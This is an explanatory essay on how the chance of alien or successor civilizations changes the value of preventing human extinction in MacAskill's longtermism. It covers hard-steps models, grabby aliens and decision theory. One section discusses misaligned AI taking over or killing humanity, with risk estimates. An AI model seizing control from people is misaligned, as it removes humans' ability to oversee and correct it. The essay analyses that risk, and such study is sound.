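# Alien civilizations and the value of humanity's future in What We Owe the Future

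## What MacAskill argues about extinction and other civilizations

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues for longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral tasks facing people today. His premises are that future people matter, that there may be very many of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and keeps its present population, eighty trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for each person alive today. A report in the book's *Supplementary Materials* puts the expected number of future lives at 100 trillion or more if humanity stays on Earth. A more speculative estimate, which allows for space settlement, is on the order of 10^30.

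MacAskill's case for preventing human extinction relies heavily on numbers like these. By extinction he means the end of *Homo sapiens* and all its descendants, including humans uploaded to computers. If another species evolved on Earth and built a civilization, or aliens reached the same stars, the count of lives would overstate the loss from our extinction. MacAskill argues that we can't rely on either.

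### Survival and trajectory change

MacAskill separates two ways of improving the long-term future. People can help civilization survive, or they can make it better for as long as it does survive. The arithmetic behind the distinction is simple:

V = average value × duration

Here V is the total value of civilization's future. Preventing extinction raises the duration, while a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good the future is if civilization survives, raises the average value. The philosopher Nick Beckstead coined the term "trajectory change" for any very long-lasting change in the value of the world. MacAskill narrowed it, with Beckstead's permission, to exclude changes in duration, as he explains in the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future.

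Whether ensuring survival or changing civilization's trajectory matters more depends on how good the future would be by default. MacAskill thinks the expected value of civilization's continuation is positive but less than 1 percent of the best future we could feasibly achieve. Making survival certain could then secure at most one hundredth of the possible value, so he thinks trajectory changes have over a hundred times the potential upside. He adds that it is often less clear how to make progress on them. His colleague Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, is much more hopeful. Ord gives humanity roughly even odds of getting close to the best possible future if it avoids major catastrophe over the next few centuries. With those odds, survival would secure about half of the possible value, and the hundredfold gap mostly disappears.

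The possibility that another civilization would replace humanity supports MacAskill's case for trajectory changes. The value of our survival is the difference in value between a future with us and one without us, and that difference shrinks if another civilization would take our place. The value of a trajectory change is the difference between two futures in which humanity survives, so a possible successor doesn't reduce it.

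### Why a successor is not assured

MacAskill begins his argument with a reason for complacency about extinction. Humans evolved about 200 million years after the first mammals, and Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. If a catastrophe killed every human but spared other mammals, there would seem to be enough time for a similar species to evolve.

It is uncertain how much time Earth has left for another civilization to evolve. Among the estimates that MacAskill collects in What We Owe The Future, one gives humans about 1.3 billion more years on Earth, and another gives complex multicellular life about 0.8 billion. Most trees and many food crops may die out sooner, because carbon dioxide levels fall as the Sun brightens. Estimates of when that happens have ranged from 100 million years to 800 million or more. MacAskill uses a cautious figure of 500 million years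 for human habitability. That is long enough to repeat the roughly 200 million years of mammalian history once, perhaps twice, but the lowest estimate is too short for even one repeat. The time needed would also depend on the catastrophe, since evolution would have less to redo if the apes survived than if most mammals died.

MacAskill then considers the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilizations. If technological civilizations arose easily, we might expect to see signs of some among the hundred billion or more stars in our galaxy. The absence of such signs suggests that at least one step from dead matter to a spacefaring civilization was extremely unlikely. Researchers use the term "hard step" for a stage so improbable that most suitable planets never pass it.

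We don't know where the hard step lies. It may have been the origin of life, or of complex cells. Every surviving animal would then already be past it, and a second technological species would be reasonably likely. Or it may have been the move from a clever animal to one that builds up technology over generations. In that case the apes and all other surviving animals would still have it ahead of them, and would most likely never pass it. We can't tell which from our own history, since we would be here to look back on it wherever the hard step fell.

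MacAskill concludes that another species could replace humanity, but that this is not assured. He adds that even if the chance of replacement were 90 percent, human extinction would remain a pressing risk, because there would still be a 10 percent chance of losing everything that could have followed. He offers the 90 percent figure as a concession to complacent readers, not as an estimate.

The last step extends the argument beyond Earth to the affectable universe, the part of the universe that anything setting out from here could ever reach or influence. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. An earlier estimate by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg was 4.3 billion reachable galaxies. If nobody else lives in that region or ever will, whether civilization ever reaches those stars depends on what happens on Earth. MacAskill says our actions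 have cosmic significance in that sense.

MacAskill uses the absence of visible alien civilizations to assess both whether aliens would replace us and whether another species on Earth would, but the two answers can differ. If the origin of life was the hard step, aliens are rare, but Earth's surviving mammals are well placed to replace us. If the hard step was technological culture, both kinds of replacement are unlikely. His claim about humanity's cosmic significance also depends on our being alone, which he does not claim to know.

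### How much of the future depends on us

MacAskill has a formal tool for questions of this kind, which he uses throughout the book. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the value that an event adds to the world into three factors:

ΔV = Sig × Per × Con

The event might be a decision that averts extinction, and it might affect whether a technological civilization originating on Earth exists. Persistence (Per) is T, the length of time that civilization lasts given the event. Contingency (Con) is the share of that time that would not have come about without the event, or ΔT/T. Significance (Sig) is the average value of each extra unit of time, or ΔV/ΔT. The product of the three simplifies to ΔV, the total value of the extra time.

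Suppose Earth has 1,000 million habitable years left, and humanity, if it survives, will use all of them. If humanity dies out today, a successor species arises after 200 million years and uses the other 800 million. Saving humanity then adds 200 million of the 1,000 million years of civilization, so Con = 200/1,000 = 0.2.

MacAskill and colleagues handle uncertainty by replacing known durations with expected ones. If the successor is only 90 percent likely, the expected duration of civilization without humanity is 0.9 × 800 = 720 million years. Saving humanity then adds 280 million years, and Con rises to 0.28.

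The result changes again if civilization can outlive Earth. Over a trillion years, a delay of 200 million years is only one part in five thousand. Con therefore falls to about 0.1, almost all of it due to the 10 percent chance that no successor ever comes.

| Time available (million years) | Chance of a successor | Expected civilization without humanity (million years) | Con |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 800 | 0.20 |
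| 1,000 | 90% | 720 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 90% | 270 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 899,820 | 0.10 |

The 500-million-year row uses MacAskill's own cautious estimate of how long Earth will remain habitable. A shorter habitable period makes humanity harder to replace, because the wait for a successor takes up a larger share of it.

These figures support the 90 percent remark in absolute terms, but less so when preventing extinction is compared with trajectory change. A contingency of 0.1 cuts the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten, which is modest when estimates of the number of future lives differ by many powers of ten. But if MacAskill is right that survival secures under 1 percent of the value of the best feasible future, and nine tenths of that would come about anyway, then survival adds less than a thousandth, and his hundredfold gap becomes a thousandfold one. Someone can accept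 that extinction remains a pressing risk and still give it a much lower priority than before.

All of this assumes that a year of the successor's civilization is worth as much as a year of ours. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their definitions make most intuitive sense when an event adds time without changing the value of the time that would have existed anyway. Suppose the successor's years are worth half as much as ours. If each million human years has a value of 1, saving humanity in the first example adds 1,000 − 400 = 600 units of value, although contingency is still 0.2. The formula gives this result only if significance is set at 3, three times the value of any human year. They also sketch an alternative that defines contingency as the share of *value* that depends on the event, ΔV/V. This gives 0.6 directly, and it seems the more natural measure when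 a replacement might be better or worse than we are.

### AI takeover

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse, might kill every human or permanently take control from us. MacAskill discusses AI takeover in chapter 4 under value lock-in, the prospect that a single set of values comes to govern the world for an extremely long time. He does not class it as extinction, though others who write about such risks often do. A pandemic that killed everyone would end civilization if no other species took our place. After an AI takeover, however, the AI systems might continue civilization, possibly for billions of years, and the question becomes how good that civilization would be.

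He divides his probability estimates the same way. In What We Owe The Future, he puts the total risk of civilization ending this century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, mostly from engineered pathogens, automated weapons and technology nobody has thought of yet. He separately puts the risk of misaligned AI taking control at around 3 percent, though he finds the term "misaligned" somewhat vague. He worries considerably more about bad human values getting locked in than about either risk.

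MacAskill commits to very little about how good an AI civilization would be. He imagines a society of AIs that reflect, reason morally and stay open to changing their minds, and says he feels clueless about whether to expect it to turn out better or worse than a world tied to human values.

The formula above does not fit this case well. If AI systems keep civilization going for as long as humans would have, preventing the takeover adds no time, so ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. The entire difference is in how good the years are. By MacAskill's definitions, preventing an AI takeover is therefore mostly an attempt at trajectory change.

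### Human extinction and total extinction

In March 2025, during a week-long online debate among effective altruists, MacAskill explicitly distinguished two meanings of "extinction". The debate was about whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to increase the value of futures in which we survive. Human extinction is the end of the human lineage, while total extinction is the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI and any later species. Human extinction does not entail total extinction, because AI might take over and build a civilization, or some descendant of today's gorillas might build one.

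The organizers meant total extinction. MacAskill thought this was the cleaner concept but expected it to confuse people, because under it most AI safety work counts as increasing the value of the future rather than preventing extinction. Someone whose overriding aim is to stop superintelligent AI from killing every human would have to vote for increasing the value of the future.

In a written discussion held as part of that debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant asked how likely total extinction was this century. MacAskill replied that the question should be how likely we are to pass a point of no return. In his scenario, an event this century might kill off *Homo sapiens* and most other mammals, after which technologically capable intelligence would never evolve again and all life on Earth would die out within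 a billion years or so. He put the probability at "idk 1%-5%". That is higher than the 0.1 to 1 percent he gave in 2022 for the end of civilization, even though the newer scenario also requires that such intelligence never evolve again. He did not explain how he reached the estimate, and it is probably best read as a rough impression.

Other answers in the same discussion varied widely, largely because people counted different things as survival. The participant who asked the question put literal total extinction at well under 1 percent, since it is hard to picture an AI catastrophe that leaves not even AI behind. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, said about 90 percent. He doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally, so he counted a takeover that wiped out the biosphere as total extinction. Toby Tremlett, who organized the event, also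 wanted to count a world with many non-conscious AI systems and no humans as extinction.

MacAskill told Tremlett's symposium that he considered lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. He thought it could come about through institutions that advanced AI enforces indefinitely, or through a situation in space where whoever holds a star system can defend it against any attacker. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, had the gut reaction that extinction was at least as likely. He was also more pessimistic about another species taking our place. He found it reasonably plausible that evolution does not tend to converge on human-like cumulative technological culture. If so, an engineered pandemic could bring about total extinction even if it left most of the animal kingdom unharmed, because no other species would ever take our place.

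## Would anyone else settle the space humanity left?

### A successor on Earth

An argument about timing supports Mogensen's doubt about a second technological species. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, trace it to the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the lifetimes of stars, so he thought it would be too much of a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as the Sun lasts. If it usually evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took far longer, nearly every planet would run out of time, and the few observers who existed would tend to arrive late. Because we did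 arrive late, Carter concluded that intelligence is hard to evolve.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the arithmetic. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time t, and intelligence requires n hard steps in order. On the rare planets that complete all of them, the average date of step m is:

m × t / (n + 1)

A single hard step would on average come halfway through the habitable period, and the last of four would come four fifths of the way through. Newer estimates put Earth's habitable lifetime at five or six billion years rather than ten. On those estimates, humans appeared about four fifths of the way through, which suggests four hard steps. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis took around half a billion years to change the atmosphere, and complex cells took another billion to transform the planet. When Watson allows for these 1.5 billion years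 of delay, the best fit falls to two or three steps.

For a successor to humanity on Earth, only the last step, from animals to technology, is likely to matter. Watson thinks that step was hard, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years, yet only one did. Mogensen holds a similar view and cites the philosopher Russell Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence* in support.

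Watson defines a hard step as one that takes longer on average than the planet's whole habitable lifetime. If technological intelligence is a hard step with a constant chance of evolving per million years, and about a fifth of Earth's habitable lifetime remains, the chance of it evolving again is at most roughly 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 percent. If 500 million years remain, MacAskill's cautious figure, the maximum is about 8 percent. Both are far below the 90 percent he was willing to grant complacent readers. The constant rate is a simplification, though, and would make these estimates too low if the surviving apes were already most of the way to technological intelligence.

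In a paper published in final form in *Science Advances* in February 2025, Mills and colleagues dispute the starting point of this reasoning. Carter couldn't think of anything that would have delayed us, so he rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly. Earth scientists can suggest several causes of delay, and the best studied is a lack of oxygen. Humans need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and Earth's atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years. On this view, we arrived late because the planet was unfit for us for the first 91 percent of its history.

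They also question whether technological intelligence is as unique as it looks. All eight earlier lists of hard steps they surveyed include the origin of *Homo sapiens*, mostly on the grounds that it happened once. But an innovation can look unique because the other lineages that had it died out, or because the first lineage to evolve it filled the niche and kept others out. Crows use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and many species pass on learned behavior. Several hominins may have had human-like intelligence before our ancestors drove them to extinction, although researchers still debate whether that happened to the Neanderthals.

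If humans are keeping other species out of the niche, our extinction would open it again. A reporter concluded in Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* that, under the new framework, another intelligent species could readily emerge if we died out. Mills and colleagues are more cautious. They present a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but do not claim to have refuted it, and they do not say that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable.

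Their alternative seems stronger for the early steps than for the last one. A lack of oxygen explains why no civilization arose a billion years ago, but the air had been breathable for some 400 million years before humans appeared. Mills and colleagues correctly point out that an industrial civilization from that period might have left no trace we could recognize, but that isn't evidence that there was one. If the other hominins were as clever as we are, that shows how easy the last step is for our close relatives, but it is little evidence of how easy it is for other animals, such as rats.

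New telescopes may settle part of the dispute. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres like ours, while Mills and colleagues expect such planets to be common if their model is right. Finding them would be evidence about how many planets evolve plants, but not about how often animals go on to build anything.

### How likely is an empty universe?

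People usually approach the question of aliens through the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of detectable civilizations in our galaxy:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per system with planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is how long a detectable civilization lasts. Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that using single guesses creates much of the puzzle.

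"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy case to show how single best guesses can hide a substantial chance that a galaxy is empty. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each is that it lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect about 100 civilizations, and the chance of there being none is around 4 in 10^44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range many times, the galaxy is empty in 21 percent of cases, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

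The real factors are far more uncertain than this, above all the fraction of planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues model the rate at which life originates with a distribution that has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and is centered on one origin per habitable planet, which is optimistic. The resulting average for N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy, is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they recombine other researchers' published guesses for each factor, those chances are 30 and 10 percent.

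These odds don't yet account for the fact that we have found no sign of aliens. Including it raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to between 39 and 85 percent, depending on which observation one uses. Failed searches for radio signals from nearby stars barely change the odds. The 85 percent figure comes from the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy, which is stronger evidence because settlers could cross the galaxy in a small fraction of its lifetime.

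A spread of 50 orders of magnitude does, to some extent, guarantee a large chance of emptiness, and the exact percentages deserve little trust. But the paper's main point holds even when its assumptions are changed a good deal. With every factor other than the origin of life set to the most optimistic guess in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is still 32 percent.

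The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations exist now, but MacAskill's question also depends on how many will arise later. Even if there are no others today, many could arise in the future, and one that arises three billion years from now could still settle the stars humanity left.

### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues do try to count the latecomers in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and his coauthors call a civilization "grabby" if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it holds. Quiet civilizations lack at least one of these traits.

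Hanson and colleagues begin with the puzzle that humans look remarkably early under the hard-steps model. If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all rises as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so nearly all intelligent life should appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. They calculate that over 99 percent of it should arrive after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

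The proposed explanation is that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent new civilizations from arising independently in the space they hold. The extra time available on long-lived planets would then make no difference, because any civilization that arises independently would have to do so early, as we did.

The model has three parameters, each with its own evidence.

| Parameter | What Hanson and colleagues fit it to | Estimate |
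|---|---|---|
| Power n, how steeply the chance of a grabby civilization rises with time | The spacing of events in Earth's history | 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Timescale k, which sets how often grabby civilizations begin | Humanity's own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | Within about a factor of two |
| Speed s, how fast they expand | The absence of visible alien territory | More than half the speed of light |

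The estimate of the power relies on the fact that hard steps tend to be evenly spaced. Life appeared around 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has around 1.1 billion years left. If each gap is typical, the first implies about 12 steps so far and the second about 4. Six is a cautious value in between.

To estimate the timescale, they assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within ten million years, and that our date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. They argue that this method works even if we never expand, just as someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, whether or not they jump.

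The speed estimate comes from a selection effect. Light from a slowly expanding civilization would travel far ahead of its frontier, and many observers would see its territory as a patch in the sky, typically much larger than the full moon. If the frontier moves at nearly the speed of light, it arrives soon after the first light does, so nearly all observers it hasn't yet reached see nothing. We see no such patches, which fits poorly with speeds below about a third of the speed of light.

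With these values, grabby civilizations arise about once per million galaxies. They already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If the model is right and humanity goes extinct, another civilization would reach the space we left fairly soon by cosmic standards.

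Whoever settled the space would probably come from far away. Taking six as the power, Hanson and colleagues find that we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilizations outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one. A ratio that high would also be bad news for us, since it would mean that civilizations like ours almost never manage to expand.

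### Does the model show that others are coming?

In their model, Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilizations exist, then estimate how fast they must be expanding for us not to have noticed them. But we would also see an empty sky if there were none. They do give reasons to think that some civilizations would expand. Species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into unoccupied territory when it offered resources, and a few civilizations that kept expanding could come to dominate the universe even if most did not. This makes it plausible that a civilization would expand once it existed, but the argument that others exist close enough to matter depends on humanity having appeared early in the universe's history.

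A rival explanation for humanity's apparently early arrival is that small, long-lived stars may be bad places for life. Their planets often keep one face permanently towards the star, are exposed to flares and may lose their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out advanced life only if it has to follow a path much like Earth's, and that ocean worlds would escape most of them. That is fair, but nobody knows whether an ocean world can produce a spacefaring civilization. By their own calculations, if no planet stays habitable for longer than ten billion years, humanity falls at about the tenth percentile of arrival dates under some settings of the model, even with six hard steps, which is not very surprising.

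The dispute over Earth's history matters here too. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the steep power law loses its main justification, and we have much less reason to think we are early.

A further difficulty is how to reason from one's own existence. Two rules dominate the discussion. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as everyone in a civilization at our stage. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all *possible* observers. The rules give different results when two universes are equally plausible, but one contains a single civilization like ours and the other contains a thousand of the same size. Self-indication favors the fuller universe by a thousand to one, because it has a thousand times as many people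 in our position. Self-sampling favors universes where our situation is typical, so it treats these two as equally likely, since every observer in both is in a position like ours.

Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model in 2022 and ran it under both rules. He found it almost certain under self-indication that many grabby civilizations will appear in the region our descendants could reach, but was about 85 percent confident under self-sampling that none will. Using three sets of starting assumptions about how common life is, he put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 68, 89 and 95 percent under self-sampling, and below 0.1 percent every time under self-indication.

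Cook thought Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used the self-sampling rule themselves, yet his own result under that rule was the opposite of theirs. In his version, the easiest way to make humanity typical is to suppose that there were few hard steps, or that planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable. In either case we are not early, so no deadline is needed to explain our timing. He added that the result reverses if one is certain that those planets can support advanced life.

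In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson (2022) replied that Cook had largely assumed his conclusion. Cook's main prior for the longest time any planet stays habitable had a median of about 10 billion years, while Hanson put the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion years. Cook's three priors for the number of hard steps had medians of 0, 1 and 3. Hanson argued that an analysis that gives so little weight to many steps and long-lived planets can't show that the two are incompatible. He accepted that few steps or short-lived planets would explain why humanity appeared when it did, but maintained that the deadline is another explanation.

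Cook conceded that his prior on the number of steps had ignored evidence from evolutionary history. But he produced a simpler model in which the deadline helps only in a narrow range of cases, where there are enough grabby civilizations to cut off latecomers but not so many that they would have prevented us too. Hanson seems right that Cook's conclusions depend heavily on his priors, and Cook seems right that the deadline helps only if the number of civilizations happens to fall in that range. Getting much further under self-sampling would require knowing whether planets around small stars can support complex life.

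Cook prefers to ask how people should act rather than what they should believe. In his analysis, someone who wants the greatest total welfare should act as if other civilizations will almost certainly come. In universes with many civilizations, more people in our position face the same choice, so a good policy does good in more places. Someone who cares about average welfare should act as if none will come, unless they expect large gains from trade with other civilizations.

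### Quiet expansion

Hanson's estimate of expansion speed, and part of the case for an empty universe, depend on expanding civilizations being easy to see. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that they might not be. He expects a civilization to start spreading between stars once AI systems can run and extend its industry in space with little help from living beings. It would send small machines instead of settlers, to preserve life and knowledge and to reduce its own risks.

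Sending probes to other stars would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a square kilometer of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather in hours. Launching one probe a year for ten thousand years would cover the roughly ten thousand target systems within 100 light-years. Probes at that speed could cross the galaxy's disk in around ten million years. None of this would require capturing a whole galaxy's starlight.

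This weakens some of the evidence that space is empty more than the rest. Astronomers have surveyed about 100,000 galaxies without finding one where a civilization uses more than 85 percent of the starlight. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this result raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38 to 54 percent, but such a survey would miss a quiet civilization. Their higher estimate of 85 percent comes from the absence of settlement near us, and Ivliev accepts that kind of inference. He thinks old civilizations with this technology would have left artifacts in or near the Solar System, and concludes that probably none arose within reach of us. However, this inference is weaker if the probes are small and quiet, because we would be less likely to have found one.

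Hanson and colleagues had already considered aliens whose territory looks only subtly different from the space around it. We could no longer infer from the empty sky how fast such aliens expand, but astronomers could search for the faint circular borders of their territory. The rest of the model still works if we would notice being inside such a territory, though we might not notice if the aliens used Ivliev's probes.

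Quiet expansion also might not fill the space humanity left, since a few small machines around each star could leave almost all of the star's energy and matter unused. Hanson's argument from selection suggests that those who use more resources would eventually outgrow those who hold back, unless the probes' makers keep control over replication, as Ivliev expects.

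## How much human survival adds if others would come

### Killing the last one percent

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because killing the last one percent would also destroy humanity's entire future.

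Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, argues that aliens could reverse this ranking. He assumes that future lives and alien lives matter as much as present human ones, and that astronomers have found strong evidence of intelligent life on a nearby planet. Civilizations would then probably be common in our galaxy, and one of them would fill the space we left. Killing the last one percent would destroy little of value beyond those people's own lives, so the deaths of the 99 percent who die in both wars would matter more. Tabarrok thinks that finding microbes nearby would support the same conclusion, and that anyone who accepts the grabby aliens model can reach it without any discovery.

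William Kiely replied under the essay that the difference between the two wars would still be the greater one, since humanity could create far more value in our solar system than exists on Earth today before any aliens arrived. The numbers support this. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and 100 trillion are still to come, the estimate in MacAskill's supplementary materials if humanity stays on Earth. Parfit's ranking would reverse only if others replaced more than 99.99 percent of those future lives. With the more speculative figure of 10^30 future lives, they would have to replace all but about one part in 10^20.

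Tabarrok is right that the difference shrinks, but it would have to shrink enormously to reverse the ranking. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, pointed out that this is the wrong test, because people who want to improve the long-term future are choosing between preventing extinction and other projects, not between preventing extinction and doing nothing. If those projects are close in value to preventing extinction, a tenfold cut in its value matters a great deal.

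### The discount

The size of the cut depends on two numbers. The recovered share, q, is the fraction of the resources humanity would have used that others would take if humanity vanished. The relative value, s, is how much value they would create per unit of resources, divided by how much we would create. If humanity's future is worth V, then the future without humanity is worth q × s × V, and preventing extinction adds the difference:

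V − q × s × V = V × (1 − q × s)

In an otherwise empty universe, q is zero and survival is worth the full V. If others would use resources exactly as well as we would (s = 1), survival is worth (1 − q)V.

Lukas Finnveden derived an equivalent formula in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). The discount applies only to survival, and q does not affect the value of a trajectory change.

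MacAskill and Ord discussed this in 2023 in online comments on Ord's work comparing ways to improve the long-term future. Maxime Riché quotes the exchange in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025). MacAskill wrote that one could reasonably assign a 90 percent chance to a technological species evolving after us, assign the same chance to aliens settling the star systems we would have settled, and expect such civilizations to be about as valuable as ours. In that case, he said, preventing human extinction would be about how interstellar resources get used, not whether they get used. He did not say the numbers were his own estimates.

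Neither of them combined the two probabilities, and the result depends on how correlated the two replacements are. If they are independent, the chance that neither comes is 0.1 × 0.1, so human survival keeps 1 percent of the value it would have in an empty universe. If they are fully correlated, so that either both come or neither does, it keeps 10 percent. The correlation depends on where the hard step fell. A hard step at technological culture would make both replacements less likely, while one at the origin of life would make only aliens less likely.

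Ord thought it more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe, but he considered the alternative plausible enough to analyze. He gave no probability. If there were a 50 percent chance of aliens and an independent 18 percent chance of a successor on Earth (the rough maximum if technological intelligence is a hard step), human survival would retain 41 percent of its value.

### Two estimates of the recovered share

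Finnveden tried to calculate the alien part of q. He started with the fraction of Earth-like planets that ever produce a civilization able to spread between galaxies. By his count, such a civilization could have reached us by now from about 1.7 × 10^16 planets. None has, so the fraction is very unlikely to be above one in 10^15.

That gives an upper limit, and our own existence raises the estimate towards it. Finnveden explains why with a simpler example. The observable universe has about 10^22 stars. If a civilization arose at one star in every 10^10, there would be a trillion of them, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. If one arose at every 10^20 stars, there would be about a hundred, and it isn't very surprising that we haven't met any. If one arose at every 10^30 stars, we would almost certainly be alone. But over a large enough region, a rate of one per 10^20 stars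 would produce 10^10 times as many civilizations just like ours as a rate of one per 10^30. If the two rates seemed equally likely to begin with, the self-indication assumption makes the higher one 10^10 times as likely.

With both considerations included, Finnveden's median estimate is that about 4 in 10^17 Earth-like planets produce an intergalactic civilization. He then simulated civilizations spreading at 80 percent of the speed of light, with each galaxy going to whoever reached it first. On average, settlers from Earth arrived first in 5 percent of the space they could reach. Without us, others would eventually have taken 64 percent of that space, and 36 percent would have stayed empty. His summary gives these figures as roughly 70 and 30 percent.

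The 70 percent is therefore a share of what humanity would have held, which is what q measures, not of the reachable universe. Aliens get the other 95 percent of the reachable universe whether or not we survive. When Finnveden varied how fast civilizations travel, how long they take to evolve and when planets formed, the recovered share stayed between about 50 and 80 percent. He said in a comment that he would believe any share from 30 to 95 percent.

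These averages cover very different universes. At Finnveden's median, a civilization from Earth gets only 0.5 percent of the space it could reach, and other civilizations would have taken nearly all of that without us. Human survival matters most in less crowded universes, where we would get much more space and fewer others would take it if we didn't.

Riché gives a higher estimate, that others would recover at least 84 percent of the resources we would have used. The estimate uses Tristan Cook's rebuilt version of the grabby aliens model, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published as *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Riché measured areas on Cook's graphs rather than rerunning the model, and treats Finnveden's 64 percent as the conservative alternative. Both estimates leave out a successor on Earth, which would raise q further if humanity died out but other animals survived.

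### Why the decision theory matters

Riché's estimate holds only if people consider more than the direct effects of their choices. Under causal decision theory, you choose the action that causes the best results. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the action that would give you the best news about the world if you learned you had taken it. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different ones when someone else's choice is correlated with yours.

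An extreme case is an exact copy, which Riché defines as someone elsewhere in a very large universe whose particles are arranged exactly as yours are. Your copy makes the same decisions you do. The copy's choice counts in evidential decision theory because your own choice is evidence of it, but not in causal decision theory, because you don't cause it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two universes are equally likely. The empty one contains only us, and we would get 20 units of space that nobody else would ever reach. The crowded one contains 1,000 exact copies of our civilization, too far apart to compete. Humanity would get 1 unit there, and others would recover 90 percent of it if we died out.

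A causal decision theorist who keeps the even odds expects humanity to get 10.5 units on average, of which others would recover 0.45, or about 4 percent. Most of the expected loss comes from the case where the universe is empty, because humanity has the most to lose there.

An evidential decision theorist counts what happens to all the copies. In the crowded universe their choice affects 1,000 units, and others would recover 900 of them. In the empty universe it affects 20 units. The recovered share is now 900/1,020, or about 88 percent, even though both people have the same beliefs about which universe they live in.

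Riché's rough calculations show the same sensitivity. For someone who ignores copies, the recovered share is at most 1 percent under Finnveden's starting assumptions, which make life extremely rare, and at most 50 percent under Cook's. Human survival would then keep at least half of the value it would have in an empty universe, and perhaps nearly all of it.

Causal decision theorists can still reach a high recovered share if they accept the self-indication assumption. They would then believe that the universe is probably crowded, so they would expect others to come even if they didn't count anyone else's choices. Finnveden prefers to count the copies' choices and not adjust his beliefs in this way. He notes that the two approaches recommend the same actions to someone who wants the greatest total value.

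Riché suggests that for someone unsure which decision theory is right, giving some credence to evidential decision theory may be enough to put significant weight on others coming, because the stakes are so much larger under that theory. This is less convincing than the rest of the argument. It requires a common scale for comparing stakes under the two theories, and it isn't obvious that there is one. It also means that a theory one thinks is probably false can determine the conclusion because it multiplies the number of people whose choices count.

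### What happens to priorities

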